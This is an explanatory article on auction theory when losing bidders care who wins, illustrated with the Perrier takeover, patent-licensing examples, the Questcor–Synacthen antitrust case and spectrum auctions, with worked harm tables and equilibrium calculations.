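# Selling or transferring an asset when the losers care who gets it

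## What the problem is and the ideas needed to follow it

An identity-dependent externality is a gain or loss to a party that did not get an asset, and its size depends on who did. For example, a firm suffers one when a competitor buys a patent, and a state suffers one when its neighbour buys missiles. Textbook auction theory mostly leaves these effects out by assuming that a losing bidder gains and loses nothing, whoever wins. Since the early 1990s, economists have worked out what changes when losers do care who wins, what they will pay to keep an asset from an owner they fear, and how a seller or regulator might arrange the transfer. The subject belongs to auction theory and mechanism design. Mechanism design is the study of how to write a *mechanism*, a set of rules that uses the parties' messages, such as bids, to determine who gets the asset and what payments are made.

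### The fight for Perrier

The usual introductory example is the takeover fight for the French mineral-water bottler Source Perrier. Late in 1991 the Agnelli family, which controlled Fiat, tried to gain control of Perrier by buying up Exor, a holding company with about a third of its shares. On 20 January 1992 the Swiss food group Nestlé and its French banking ally countered with an offer of 1,475 francs for every Perrier share, according to the chronology in Di Siena (1992), *Perrier, oggi a Parigi si firma la pace*. The outcome also mattered a great deal to the French food group BSN, which owned Evian and Badoit and with them a fifth of the French bottled-water market, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Passion for Perrier Adds Fizz to European Merger Boom* reported that February. BSN backed Nestlé, though it might have been expected to want such a giant kept out of Perrier. Jehiel and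 Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, quote The Economist's explanation that BSN's boss "fears the Agnellis more than Nestle".

In their telling, BSN expected to lose Perrier to the Agnellis, so it withdrew and sold its own minority holding to Nestlé, the rival it feared less. But BSN also wanted Nestlé to win because, under an agreement of 30 January, Nestlé would sell it Perrier's Volvic source if the bid succeeded. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 22 July 1992* (1992) sets out that agreement. Instead of simply stepping aside, BSN made its own bid for Exor on 21 February, at 1,433 francs a share against the Agnellis' 1,320. Di Siena reports that BSN's boss wanted to force the parties to negotiate. French courts then cut the block of Perrier shares that the Agnelli side could use from about 48% to under 24%, and in late March everyone settled. Nestlé got Perrier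 for about $2.6 billion, the price given in the Los Angeles Times' *$2.6-Billion Nestle Bid Ends Battle for Perrier* (1992), up from an earlier $2.3 billion. BSN got Volvic, and the Agnellis got Exor's Paris property, the Château Margaux vineyard and a healthy profit on their shares.

Market shares don't make it obvious why BSN should have feared the Agnellis more than Nestlé. Nestlé already bottled Vittel and Hépar in France, whereas the Agnelli group had left the mineral water business in December 1991, when it sold its Italian water interests to BSN. However, the European Commission's *Cas n° IV/M.187* (1992) records that the group owned 5.8% of BSN through a company called IFIL, whose president sat on BSN's board. A shareholder with a board seat and a large rival water business might well worry BSN more than an ordinary competitor would, but that is a guess about BSN's motive. Its conduct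 is consistent with fear of the Agnellis, a desire for Volvic, or both.

People who drink bottled water had the most to lose from the settlement but took no part in it. Nestlé and BSN together would have dominated French bottled water, and the Commission's competition chief, Leon Brittan, worried that drinkers would pay higher prices. Under the remedy described by Jackson (1992) in *Brands must flow in water deal*, Nestlé could keep Perrier only if it sold a group of other brands to a single strong buyer, who could not sell them back to either company for at least ten years. Those brands held about 20% of the French market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1992).

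### Values, harms and the status quo

Economists reduce a situation like this to a few numbers. They set everyone's payoff to zero in the *status quo*, where the seller keeps the asset. The *stand-alone value* v(i) is what party i gains from owning the asset, relative to the status quo. The *harm table* lists, for each possible owner i and each other party j, the loss h(i,j) that j suffers if i becomes the owner. A negative entry is a benefit.

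For competing firms both kinds of number come straight from profits. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, define them this way:

- v(i) = i's profit if i owns the asset, minus i's profit in the status quo
- h(i,j) = j's profit in the status quo, minus j's profit if i owns the asset

Suppose BSN earns 20 in the status quo, 26 if it owns Perrier, 17 if Nestlé does and 11 if the Agnellis do. Then v(BSN) = 6, h(Nestlé, BSN) = 3 and h(Agnelli, BSN) = 9. These figures and the others in the following table are invented, but they follow the pattern of the real case.

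| New owner | Owner's stand-alone value | Loss to Agnelli | Loss to Nestlé | Loss to BSN | Value minus harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnelli | 12 | – | 4 | 9 | −1 |
| Nestlé | 10 | 1 | – | 3 | 6 |
| BSN | 6 | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column measures *efficiency*, which is the owner's stand-alone value minus the harms to everyone else. Prices do not affect it, because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. The *efficient owner* is the party with the largest total, and it can be the seller. Here it is Nestlé. The Agnellis have the highest stand-alone value, but a sale to them would be less efficient than no sale.

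The total depends on whose losses we count. Jehiel and colleagues add up the payoffs of the seller and the potential buyers. If we add French water drinkers to the table, with a loss of 8 if Nestlé wins, the total for that outcome falls from 6 to −2. Brittan in effect counted their loss when he intervened.

The basic model also assumes that no contract can reduce the harms. This is defensible for patents. A firm that buys a cost-cutting patent could promise its rivals' supplier to limit output, but buyer and seller would later be tempted to renegotiate the promise at the rivals' expense. The assumption plainly failed in the Perrier affair, where the Volvic agreement changed how a Nestlé victory would affect BSN. If Volvic was worth 5 to BSN in the invented figures, the agreement would change h(Nestlé, BSN) from 3 to −2.

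### Why refusing to take part gives no protection

In most models of selling, a buyer who dislikes the terms can walk away and be no worse off than before. That fallback is the buyer's *outside option*, and analysts normally treat it as a fixed number. With identity-dependent harms, it varies with who gets the asset. Even if BSN doesn't bid for Perrier, it still has to compete with whoever buys it. BSN's payoff from staying out is 0 if nobody gets the shares, −3 if Nestlé does and −9 if the Agnellis do.

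In the model, the seller cannot make a party that stays away pay, or force the asset on it. But that party loses any say over where the asset goes, and the seller may be able to use that. Much depends on *commitment*, the ability to bind oneself in advance to an action one may later not want to take. If the seller can commit to what it will do if BSN refuses, it in effect chooses BSN's outside option.

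### Caring who owns, what others know, and what others pay

Economists use "externality" for several easily confused things in an auction. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005) distinguish them in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, and the Perrier fight can illustrate each.

An *allocative externality* arises when someone cares about what others receive. Identity-dependent externalities, such as BSN's preference for Nestlé over the Agnellis, are one type. The cause need not be commercial. In *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, Kodritsch (2011) separates strategic cases, where the new owner changes how the parties deal with each other afterwards (as when a neighbour acquires a nuclear bomb), from cases of taste, such as caring which country hosts the football World Cup.

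With an *informational externality*, one party has private information that affects how much another party gains or loses. Perrier had withdrawn its bottles worldwide after traces of benzene turned up in some of them in the United States. If Nestlé had known better than BSN how quickly the brand would recover, Nestlé's knowledge would have mattered to BSN's estimate of Perrier's worth, even if BSN had not cared who owned it. Informational externalities give rise to the "winner's curse", in which a bidder learns from winning that everyone else valued the asset less. A bidder in the Perrier table can also regret winning, even though it knew every number, because it paid heavily to keep a rival out.

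The third case, caring about what others pay, is called a financial externality. Because IFIL owned 5.8% of BSN, the Agnellis bore part of the cost as shareholders whenever BSN overpaid. Spiteful bidders and bidders in charity auctions also care about what others pay. The survey mentions this literature but leaves it aside, as does most work on identity-dependent harm.

### Auction rules and a few terms from game theory

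In a *first-price* auction each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A *second-price* auction also uses sealed bids, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an *ascending* auction the price rises publicly and bidders drop out until one remains. In any of these auctions the seller can set a *reserve price*, the lowest price at which it will sell. If no bid reaches the reserve, the seller keeps the asset and the status quo continues.

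Without externalities, a bidder in a second-price auction should simply bid what the asset is worth to her. Suppose she values it at 10. Her bid decides whether she wins, but the best rival bid sets the price. If that rival bid is 8, any bid above 8 wins at a price of 8, so lowering her bid to 9 saves nothing, and lowering it to 7 forfeits a gain of 2. If the best rival bid is 11, she can win only by bidding more than 11, and then she loses 1. Bidding 10 is therefore never worse than any other bid, whatever the others do, as William Vickrey showed in 1961. By the same reasoning, she should stay in an ascending auction until the price reaches 10.

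The argument depends on the asset having a single value to each bidder, and with identity-dependent harm it doesn't. BSN will pay up to the difference between its position if it wins and its position if it loses, which depends on who wins instead. In general, bidder i will pay up to v(i) + h(k,i) to stop k from becoming owner. BSN will therefore pay up to 15 if the Agnellis would otherwise win, 9 if Nestlé would, and 6 if nobody would. Paying more than the stand-alone value to keep an asset from a feared rival is *pre-emptive bidding*. A bidder in an ascending auction can see which rivals are still in, but in a sealed-bid auction she has to guess who would win if she didn't.

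Because each party's bid depends on guesses about the others' bids, economists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Suppose the three companies bid in a first-price auction, with the figures in the table and bids in steps of 0.1. Nestlé bids 13, the Agnellis bid 12.9 and BSN bids nothing.

- Nestlé wins and ends up at 10 − 13 = −3. If it bid too little to win, the Agnellis would take Perrier and Nestlé would be at −4.
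- The Agnellis sit at −1. Outbidding Nestlé at 13.1 would leave them at −1.1.
- BSN is at −3, and outbidding Nestlé would take it to −7.1.

A tie at 12.9 or 13 would help nobody either, so these bids are an equilibrium. All three companies, including the winner, end up worse off than under the status quo, and the seller collects 3 more than Perrier's stand-alone value to Nestlé. Other equilibria may exist. In a Nash equilibrium, no bidder can gain by changing its bid if it expects the others' bids, but the concept alone doesn't determine which bids to expect.

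### Where the idea came from

The oldest strand is pre-emptive patenting. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist may buy a patent for which it has no use. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 alone, but each firm will earn 30 if a newcomer gets the patent. The newcomer will pay up to 30. The monopolist stands to lose 70 and will pay up to 70, so it gets the patent and the monopoly persists. In the terms used above, v is 0 for the monopolist and 30 for the newcomer, and h(newcomer, monopolist) is 70. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result depends on nobody reselling the patent. The example has only two firms, so the monopolist has just one rival to fear and the choice between a worse and a better rival never arises.

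Work on patent licensing extended the analysis to more firms. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *How to License Intangible Property*, studied a laboratory that sells licences to companies competing in the same product market. Each company's demand for a licence depends on the others' purchases, so the laboratory can earn more than it would by posting an ordinary price. But this literature generally assumed that the buyers were alike, so a firm cared how many rivals held a licence but not which ones.

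Real licensors care which firm gets a license. Jehiel and Moldovanu retell a case from Katharine Rockett's 1990 study of a patent holder that picks its own competitors. In 1947 Du Pont, facing an antitrust suit over cellophane, dropped a planned expansion and licensed Olin Industries. Having a second competitor besides Sylvania, an existing licensee, would help Du Pont in court, and Olin was small. Du Pont also seems to have wanted to discourage a much more dangerous entrant, Dow Chemical.

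The modern problem combines several bidders with unequal harms. In *Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, Funk (1993) analysed auctions in which a bidder's valuation depends on who would win if he lost. Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu published a first paper in 1995, on how such harms delay negotiations. The two 1996 papers followed, including *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, written with Ennio Stacchetti. Over the next decade, they extended the theory to private information and resale.

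### The assets it has been used for

The central cases are still sales of companies and patents, including privatisations and mergers in industries with few firms. Governments' sales of mobile-phone licences also fit, because a licence's value to an operator depends on which competitors hold the others. The title of the nuclear paper refers to the arsenal that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. Who ends up with the asset also matters when AI chips are sold to companies in a rival country. Other writers have applied the approach to hazardous-waste sites, emission permits and the right to retaliate in trade disputes.

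The same problem can arise with a contract. When South Korea invited bids for a high-speed railway in the early 1990s, it required the winner to transfer technology to local firms, which would help create a new low-cost competitor for all the bidders. The French-British and German bidders would have handed over newer technology than the Japanese consortium, so each loser had a reason beyond losing the contract to care who won.

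Much of this work is theory illustrated by a real case, and the harms in those cases are rarely measured. Takeovers offer one of the better tests. If every firm in an industry loses when a competitor buys the target, the theory predicts that the buyer will pay more than the target's stand-alone value. According to Jehiel and Moldovanu's survey, József Molnár has tested predictions of this kind on merger data. Individual motives are harder to identify. A sports team might sign a second quarterback to keep him from a rival or because its first one is injured, and an outsider will usually struggle to tell which.

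## Working out who gains and who loses under each possible owner

To fill in a harm table, an analyst forecasts every party's profit in the status quo and under each possible owner, then subtracts to get the stand-alone values v(i) and the harms h(i,j). The forecasts are harder than the subtraction because they depend on how the parties will compete afterwards. Someone also has to decide whose gains and losses belong in the table.

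### One patent and three firms

Suppose firms A, B and C make the same product at a cost of 20 per unit, and the market price is 100 minus their total output. A laboratory is selling a patent on a better process, which only the buyer may use. Because the firms' plants differ, the patent would cut the buyer's unit cost by 12 if A bought it, 8 if B did and 4 if C did.

Assume that each firm chooses how much to make, taking the others' output as given. Economists call this Cournot competition, and Jehiel and Moldovanu use it for their own patent example. One more unit earns a firm the price minus its unit cost, but it also lowers the price by 1 on everything the firm sells. The firm therefore expands until its output equals its margin (price minus unit cost), which makes its profit the margin squared. Adding up the three outputs and putting the sum into the price rule gives:

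- price = (100 + the sum of the three unit costs) / 4

In the status quo the price is 160/4 = 40, so each firm makes 20 units at a margin of 20 and earns 400.

If A gets the patent, the unit costs become 8, 20 and 20, and the price falls to 148/4 = 37. A's margin is now 29 and its profit 841, so v(A) = 841 − 400 = 441. B and C each have a margin of 17 and earn 289, so each loses 111. Together, the three firms gain 441 − 111 − 111 = 219. The same steps with B or C as the owner give the rest of the table.

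| Owner | Price | Owner's stand-alone value | Harm to each rival | Total for the firms | Consumers' gain | Total with consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 441 | 111 | 219 | 184.5 | 403.5 |
| B | 38 | 276 | 76 | 124 | 122 | 246 |
| C | 39 | 129 | 39 | 51 | 60.5 | 111.5 |
| Nobody | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Consumers gain because the price falls. If A owns the patent, they save 3 on each of the 60 units they already bought, which comes to 180. They also buy 3 more units, which are worth an average of 1.5 more to them than the price they pay, and this adds 4.5.

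A is the efficient owner whether or not consumers are counted. But its rivals' combined losses would equal half of its gain, and the share would be 60% if the patent went to C, whose improvement is the smallest. A's rivals would also pay to keep the patent from A, which affects the bidding in an auction.

### Whom to count

A small change to the example can make the answer depend on whether consumers are counted. Suppose C starts out as a high-cost producer, at 36 per unit, and the patent is useful only to C, whose cost it would cut to 28. The price would fall from 44 to 42. C's profit would rise from 64 to 196, a gain of 132, while A and B would each drop from 576 to 484, a loss of 92. The total for the firms is 132 − 184 = −52, so they are better off as a group if the laboratory keeps the patent unused. But consumers would gain 114, which brings the total to +62.

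The firms lose overall because C, still the least efficient of the three, takes sales from the other two and because they all sell at a lower price. Jehiel and Moldovanu use this kind of market to explain "sleeping patents". When the improvement is moderate, a more efficient rival may buy the patent just to leave it unused, so consumers never get the lower price.

Adding consumers' gains to profits assumes that a dollar counts the same whoever receives it. Not everyone accepts that, and an authority with a mandate to protect consumers may give profits no weight at all, so it helps to work out which weights would change the decision. In the last example, C should get the patent if a dollar to consumers counts for at least as much as 46 cents of profit (52 divided by 114). Most people would presumably accept that, so the exact weight matters little here.

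The seller may suffer harm too. A firm that licenses its technology to a competitor loses sales, and a government that sells a weapon may later face it. Jehiel and Moldovanu treat this as a mere change of variables, subtracting the seller's loss when i becomes owner from what i pays. The seller then needs at least that much from i to break even. But counting the seller's loss can change which owner is efficient. If the laboratory in the first example would lose 100 in consulting fees from A once A had the patent, including the laboratory would reduce the firms' total under A's ownership from 219 to 119. B, at 124, would then be the efficient owner. If consumers are counted as well, A is still ahead, by 303.5 to 246.

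Governments often care about more than revenue. Jehiel and Moldovanu note in their survey that the governments selling third-generation mobile licences in Europe around 2000 were concerned about consumers. They therefore cared how many licences went to new entrants and whether the winners were local or foreign.

A party belongs in the table if its losses matter to whoever is judging the transfer, or if it can affect the outcome by bidding, suing or paying the seller. Consumers usually qualify only because their losses matter. They rarely bid, so a forecast of who will win can omit them, but a judgment about who should win may be wrong without them. A hostile competitor may qualify only because it can affect the outcome. A regulator that cares nothing for a monopolist's lost profits still needs to know how large they are, because they determine how much the monopolist will pay.

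An analyst can easily count the same loss twice when one party owns part of another. A loss of 9 to BSN would have cost the Agnelli side about 0.5 through IFIL's 5.8% stake in BSN. Adding IFIL's share to BSN's full loss would count that 0.5 twice.

### Does it matter who owns it, or only how many do?

A full table for n potential owners has n × (n − 1) harms, or 6 for three firms and 90 for ten. A short list can replace the table if only the number of licence holders matters, as in the early licensing research. That would be reasonable in the first example if the patent cut costs by 8 for whichever firm owned it. Any owner would then gain 276 and each rival would lose 76, so no firm would care which rival won.

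When the cost cuts are unequal, the harm depends on the owner, although both losers in that example still suffer equally. If one loser sold more units than the other, the same fall in price would cost it more, so harm can differ by victim as well as by owner. Harm varies in both ways with mobile licences, because an operator's profit depends on the number of competitors in its country and on whether they are small local firms or multinationals that can offer seamless service across borders. When several licences are for sale, the table needs a row for each combination of owners rather than for each owner.

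### Harm that depends on what the owner does next

Each number in the table depends on a forecast of how the firms will behave. Suppose the three firms in the first example compete on price instead of output. With equal costs, they undercut each other until the price is 20 and nobody makes a profit. If A gets the patent, it charges just under 20, sells 80 units and earns about 960. B and C still earn nothing, as they did before, so every harm in the table is zero. Consumers gain almost nothing because the price barely moves. An analyst who can't tell which kind of competition will follow should fill in the table both ways.

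A buyer may promise to license the patent to everyone or to limit its output. If nobody can enforce the promise, the table should show what the buyer will want to do once it owns the asset. If a court or regulator can enforce it, the easiest solution is to add a row such as "A with a duty to license B", which is in effect a different owner from "A". In the first example, suppose the licence is free and cuts B's cost by 8. The price then falls to 35, and A's stand-alone value drops from 441 to 329. B gains 129 instead of losing 111, but C's loss grows from 111 to 175 because C now faces two improved competitors.

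### What bids and documents reveal

The best-documented recent case involves Acthar, the standard treatment for infantile spasms, a rare seizure disorder in babies. Questcor sold Acthar, the only drug of its type on the American market, and had raised the price from $40 a vial in 2001 to more than $34,000. Doctors in Europe and Canada used a similar synthetic drug, Synacthen, whose owner, Novartis, decided in late 2011 to sell the American rights. Three companies made formal offers and planned to sell Synacthen in the United States for much less than Acthar. According to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2017), which the US Federal Trade Commission and five states brought against Questcor and its new parent, Mallinckrodt, Questcor learned in October 2012 that at least one other company wanted Synacthen. It immediately contacted Novartis and made an offer after limited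 research into the drug. In June 2013 it won the rights with at least $135 million in guaranteed payments.

The complaint contains rough entries for Questcor's part of a harm table. Only months before Questcor began pursuing Synacthen, its senior officials questioned whether the drug would bring the company any positive value, which suggests a v close to zero. Yet Questcor feared that a competitor with an approved version could "decimate its business", and Acthar's American sales exceeded $1 billion in 2015. It seems to have mattered little to Questcor which of the three companies won, since all three planned to develop the drug for the United States and its harm depended on whether anyone did.

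One competing bidder, Retrophin, had offered $16 million, according to its own lawsuit, which BioWorld reported. The $119 million gap between that offer and Questcor's is probably only a rough measure of what Questcor would pay to avoid harm. The three other formal offers also included payments on regulatory approval and substantial royalties, so if Retrophin's $16 million left these out, the true gap was smaller. But Questcor might have been willing to pay much more than it bid, since a winning bid shows only the least the winner would pay.

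The FTC acknowledged that approval was also far from certain. Suppose a competitor had a one-in-five chance of getting Synacthen to market. An expected loss of $119 million would imply a loss of $595 million if the competitor succeeded, which is plausible for a company that depended on one drug with such sales. The one-in-five figure is invented, and doubling it would halve the implied loss.

Questcor said it wanted Synacthen for new uses, but the companies settled before a trial could test that claim. They agreed to pay $100 million and to license the drug to a developer that the FTC approved. Mallinckrodt admitted no wrongdoing, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Mallinckrodt and FTC Resolve Questcor Matter*. Still, when a company doubts that an asset has any value to it but outbids three others that want to use it, its bid is hard to explain except by the harm to others.

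The case also shows that the choice of efficient owner can depend on whom we count. A monopolist usually earns more than two competitors would earn together, so Questcor would probably have appeared to be the efficient owner in a table limited to the companies. That table would have left out patients and insurers, who were not among the bidders and paid over $100,000 for some courses of treatment.

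In 2013 the US Justice Department warned the communications regulator that big mobile operators might buy spectrum to keep it from smaller ones. In its letter, quoted by The Register (2013), the department said an incumbent's bid includes the benefit of "preventing rivals from improving their service". Economists Incorporated's *DOJ and AT&T Dispute Rules for Spectrum Auctions* explains the department's terms. "Use value" is what the spectrum is worth in a competitive market, roughly v(i). "Foreclosure value" is the extra gain from denying the spectrum to others, which corresponds to the harm the bidder avoids.

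In a follow-up letter, the Department of Justice (2014) inferred the risk of foreclosure from the industry's high concentration, high margins and scarce inputs. AT&T replied that the theory was "far afield from the real world", according to TV Technology's *Justice Department wants to limit major telcos' involvement in spectrum auctions*. High margins make foreclosure more profitable, since each customer kept is worth more. But they show only that an operator would have a motive, and they don't provide a number for the table.

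### Estimating harm from share prices

For listed companies, an analyst can measure how competitors' shares react when a takeover is announced. The usual method, an event study, estimates how much each share would have moved with the market and treats the rest of its movement as an "abnormal return". Multiplying that return by the competitor's market value gives its gain or loss in money, which is in principle the figure to enter in the harm table.

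Molnár (2007), in *Pre-emptive horizontal mergers*, used the method to test whether firms overpay for targets to keep them from competitors. The returns of buyers and their close competitors were strongly correlated around mergers, as Molnár's model of pre-emption predicts. But the returns of firms in the same industry also respond to the same news, so the correlation alone can't establish that the buyer was trying to keep the target from a competitor.

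Later work with far more data shows how serious this difficulty is. Valta (2023), in *Industry Asset Revaluations around Public and Private Acquisitions*, summarises a study with François Derrien, Laurent Frésard and Victoria Slabik of 7,994 American takeovers between firms in the same industry from 1990 to 2015. They measured 252,979 share-price reactions of other firms in those industries. On average, these firms' shares fell by 0.11% to 0.20% when the target was a private company and rose by 0.07% to 0.34% when it was listed on the stock market. For a firm worth $5 billion, that fall is $5.5 million to $10 million.

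The four economists think these movements reflect doubts about the industry's share prices more than competitive harm. Managers know their industry better than investors do, and a manager who buys a private company when listed ones are available may think the listed ones are overpriced. Investors infer this and mark down the whole industry. Consistent with this explanation, shares that already looked overvalued fell most, while the reactions had little to do with a firm's size, profitability or access to finance.

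*The Effects of Acquisitions on the Value of Rivals*, an earlier paper from the same group, interpreted negative reactions as harm from competition. It found larger falls in concentrated industries and linked them to weaker later performance and a higher risk of bankruptcy. Both explanations may be partly right, so −0.11% can't be used directly in a harm table. It is also an average over about 32 firms per deal, many of them presumably distant competitors, so a close competitor could lose much more.

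Even the sign of h can vary. Clougherty and Duso studied large mergers for which experts had identified the relevant competitors, and found that those competitors' shares generally rose when the merger was announced. This would make sense if a merger reduces competition and lets everyone charge more, in which case h is negative. A merger that cuts the buyer's costs has the opposite effect on competitors, as the patent did. The change in share price reflects only the net of these two effects.

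Share-price changes can also mislead if investors already expected a deal. Fridolfsson and Stennek (1999), in *Why Mergers Reduce Profits and Raise Share Prices*, point out that a firm's share price already reflects the risk that others will merge without it. Say a firm is worth 100 if no merger ever happens, 90 if it takes part in one and 70 if it is left out. If investors are sure that a merger is coming and think either role equally likely, its shares trade at 80. If the firm is then left out, they fall by only 10, although it is worth 30 less than it would be with no merger. If it takes part, they rise by 10, although it is worth 10 less than with no merger. Tunyi (2020), in *Revisiting acquirer returns*, finds that buyers in unanticipated deals gained 5.4% to 7.5% in the seven days around the bid, whereas the low returns found in earlier studies were confined to deals the market had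 largely foreseen.

Share prices carry some information about competition. Filson, Olfati and Radoniqi's *Evaluating Mergers in the Presence of Dynamic Competition Using Impacts on Rivals* found that competitors' returns around large pharmaceutical mergers predicted the merged firm's later research spending relative to its size. That spending was lower when competitors gained more, which fits a merger that softens competition. Patent records offer evidence that doesn't rely on investors' reactions. Grimpe and Hussinger's *Pre-empting Technology Competition Through Firm Acquisitions* (2007) used the European Patent Office's application procedure to measure how far patents could keep others out of a technology, and found significant evidence that firms buy competitors to keep others out in this way.

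Takeover premiums are harder to use. The premium is the amount a buyer pays above the target's earlier market value, and it includes expected cost savings and overconfidence as well as any payment to keep others out. Announcements also fill in at most one row of the table, because investors react to the buyer that appears. A model like the one for the patent still has to supply the harms under the other possible owners. A contested takeover such as Perrier is a partial exception, since investors learn something about a different owner from each new bid.

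With estimates this rough, an analyst should check how large an error would change the decision. In the first patent example, the firms' combined total is 95 higher under A's ownership than under B's. With everything else unchanged, B would become the efficient owner only if A's ownership cost A's rivals 43% more than the estimated 222. If the plausible error is smaller than that, A is still the efficient owner.

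## What an ordinary auction does when losers care who wins

Suppose the laboratory in the first patent example sells its patent in an ascending auction. The patent is worth 441 to firm A, 276 to B and 129 to C. If no firm cared which of the others got it, C would drop out at 129 and B at 276, and A would win at 276. But B loses 111 if A wins, so B would pay up to 276 + 111 = 387 rather than let A have the patent. B stays in until 387, and A wins at that price.

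A pays all of the extra 111 that the laboratory receives, so A's gain falls from 165 to 54. B and C still lose 111 each. The efficient owner has won, but the three firms together are 168 worse off than if the laboratory had never offered the patent.

### No bidder has a single value

Adding value and harm in the same way gives the most that each firm will pay against each rival:

| Bidder | To stop A | To stop B | To stop C | If nobody else would win |
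|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 517 | 480 | 441 |
| B | 387 | – | 315 | 276 |
| C | 240 | 205 | – | 129 |

B's limit varies from 276 to 387, but in this example that does no damage, because A will outbid both rivals whatever they expect.

The same arithmetic applies when companies compete to supply something. *Auctions with Downstream Interaction among Buyers* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2000) retells a story from The Economist about Rolls-Royce winning an order to supply engines for Singapore Airlines' new Boeing 777s. Its American rivals, Pratt & Whitney and General Electric, had been prepared to lose money on the order, and they assumed that Rolls-Royce had accepted an even bigger loss. Missing such a prestigious order would weaken an engine maker in later deals with other airlines, so each company had a reason to bid below the cost of filling the order.

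### Why two bidders are predictable and three are not

With two bidders, each can lose to only one rival, so a single number captures how much each gains by winning rather than losing. *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2011) points out that such an auction is an ordinary one with modified values. Jehiel and Moldovanu proved in 1996 that in a first-price auction, the bidder with the larger sum of value and harm from losing wins in every equilibrium and pays at least the other bidder's sum.

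That bidder is also the more efficient owner of the two. Bidder 1 wins if v(1) + h(2,1) > v(2) + h(1,2). Rearranging gives v(1) − h(1,2) > v(2) − h(2,1), which means the total value is higher when bidder 1 owns the asset than when bidder 2 does. But selling to either bidder may be a mistake. If both value the asset at 10 and each would lose 15 if the other got it, both will pay up to 25, but the total after the sale is 10 − 15 = −5, so the bidders and the seller together would do better with no sale.

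Adding a third bidder can make the outcome unpredictable. In Jehiel and Moldovanu's example, three bidders all value the asset equally, say at 10. Bidders 1 and 2 would each lose 6 if the other won, and each would lose 2 if bidder 3 won. Bidder 3 would lose 4 if either of them won. All three bidders know these numbers.

In one equilibrium, 1 and 2 race each other. Each will pay up to 10 + 6 = 16 to stop the other, and one of them wins at about 16. Bidder 3 would pay only 14 to stop either, so it stays on the sidelines. In the other equilibrium, 1 and 2 both stop at 12, which is the most either will pay to stop bidder 3, and 3 wins by bidding slightly more. Leaving out the tiny bidding steps, the results are:

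| | 1 or 2 wins the race | 3 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 16 | 12 |
| Bidder 1 | −6 | −2 |
| Bidder 2 | −6 | −2 |
| Bidder 3 | −4 | −2 |
| Total | 0 | 6 |

Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on who each bidder believes would win if it lost. If bidder 1 expects bidder 2 to bid up to 16, it expects to lose to 2 if it drops out, so winning is worth paying 16. If it expects 2 to stop at 12, it expects to lose to bidder 3 instead, so winning is not worth more than 12. Bidder 2 reasons the same way about bidder 1, so either belief is self-fulfilling when both bidders hold it. With only two bidders, beliefs about who would win don't matter because the loser always loses to the same rival. Jehiel and Moldovanu show in their survey that the same two outcomes arise in a second-price auction.

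All three bidders prefer the second outcome, and the seller prefers the first. The winner of the race pays 16 for something worth 10 and ends up no better off than the loser. Unlike a bidder facing the winner's curse, it can't protect itself by bidding less, because the asset would then go to the rival whose ownership would hurt it most.

Paes Leme and colleagues proved that a first-price auction with such harms always has an equilibrium that survives a demanding test. The test discards a bid if some other bid never does worse and sometimes does better, then repeats this with the bids that remain. Narayan, Prebet and Vetta (2019), in *The Declining Price Anomaly is not Universal in Multi-Buyer Sequential Auctions*, explain how to find each bidder's highest surviving bid. In their method, the price rises and each bidder stays in as long as at least one remaining rival is worth beating at that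 price. In the example, bidder 3 leaves at 14, and bidders 1 and 2 leave at 16. Any bid up to those limits passes the test. Bids of about 12 are below all three limits, so the test rules out neither the race nor the cheap sale to bidder 3.

In the same procedure with the invented Perrier figures, the Agnellis leave at 13. BSN would have paid up to 15 to stop the Agnellis but will pay only 9 to stop Nestlé, while Nestlé would have paid up to 14 to stop the Agnellis but will pay only 12 to stop BSN. Both therefore want to leave as soon as the Agnellis do, and whichever is slower ends up owning Perrier. The figures don't determine which one that will be, but the total is 6 if it's Nestlé and 3 if it's BSN.

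### Bidding without knowing the others' numbers

Real bidders seldom know so much. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1999), in *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities*, gave each bidder private knowledge of its own value and of the harm it would suffer from each possible winner. They assumed that the bidders look alike beforehand, in the sense that nobody has grounds to think one rival likelier to win than another, and that the seller always sells. The second-price auction then has exactly one equilibrium in which all bidders follow the same rule:

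- bid = own value + average harm from the other bidders

A bidder who values the asset at 10, and would lose 6 if one rival won it and 2 if the other did, bids 14. The reasoning is close to Vickrey's. If the best rival bid is 13, winning leaves the bidder at −3, while losing would cost it 4 on average, so it does better to bid above 13. If the best rival bid is 15, winning would leave it at −5, which is worse than the average loss of 4, so it does better to bid below 15.

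A bid based on the average harm can turn out too high or too low. If the rival who bid 13 was the less harmful one, the bidder has paid 3 more than the asset is worth to it to avoid a loss of 2. If the rival who bid 15 was the more harmful one, the bidder has lost 6, when winning would have meant a loss of only 5. A sealed bid is a single number, so the bidder can't offer 16 against one rival and 12 against the other. When everyone knows which rival is likely to win, the bidder should give more weight to the harm from that rival.

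### What a reserve price does

For two bidders who would each lose a fixed amount e if the other won, the 2000 paper finds this equilibrium in a second-price auction with reserve R:

- a bidder whose value is at least R bids its value plus e
- a bidder whose value is below R doesn't make a serious bid

There are therefore no serious bids between R and R + e. With a reserve of 10 and a harm of 6, a bidder with a value of 8 would pay up to 14 to stop its rival, but it still doesn't bid. If the rival's value is 10 or more, the rival bids at least 16, which is more than the bidder is willing to pay. If the rival's value is below 10, the rival doesn't bid, so the bidder would be paying 10 for something worth 8 when it could have left the asset with the seller. A bidder with a value of 10 bids 16.

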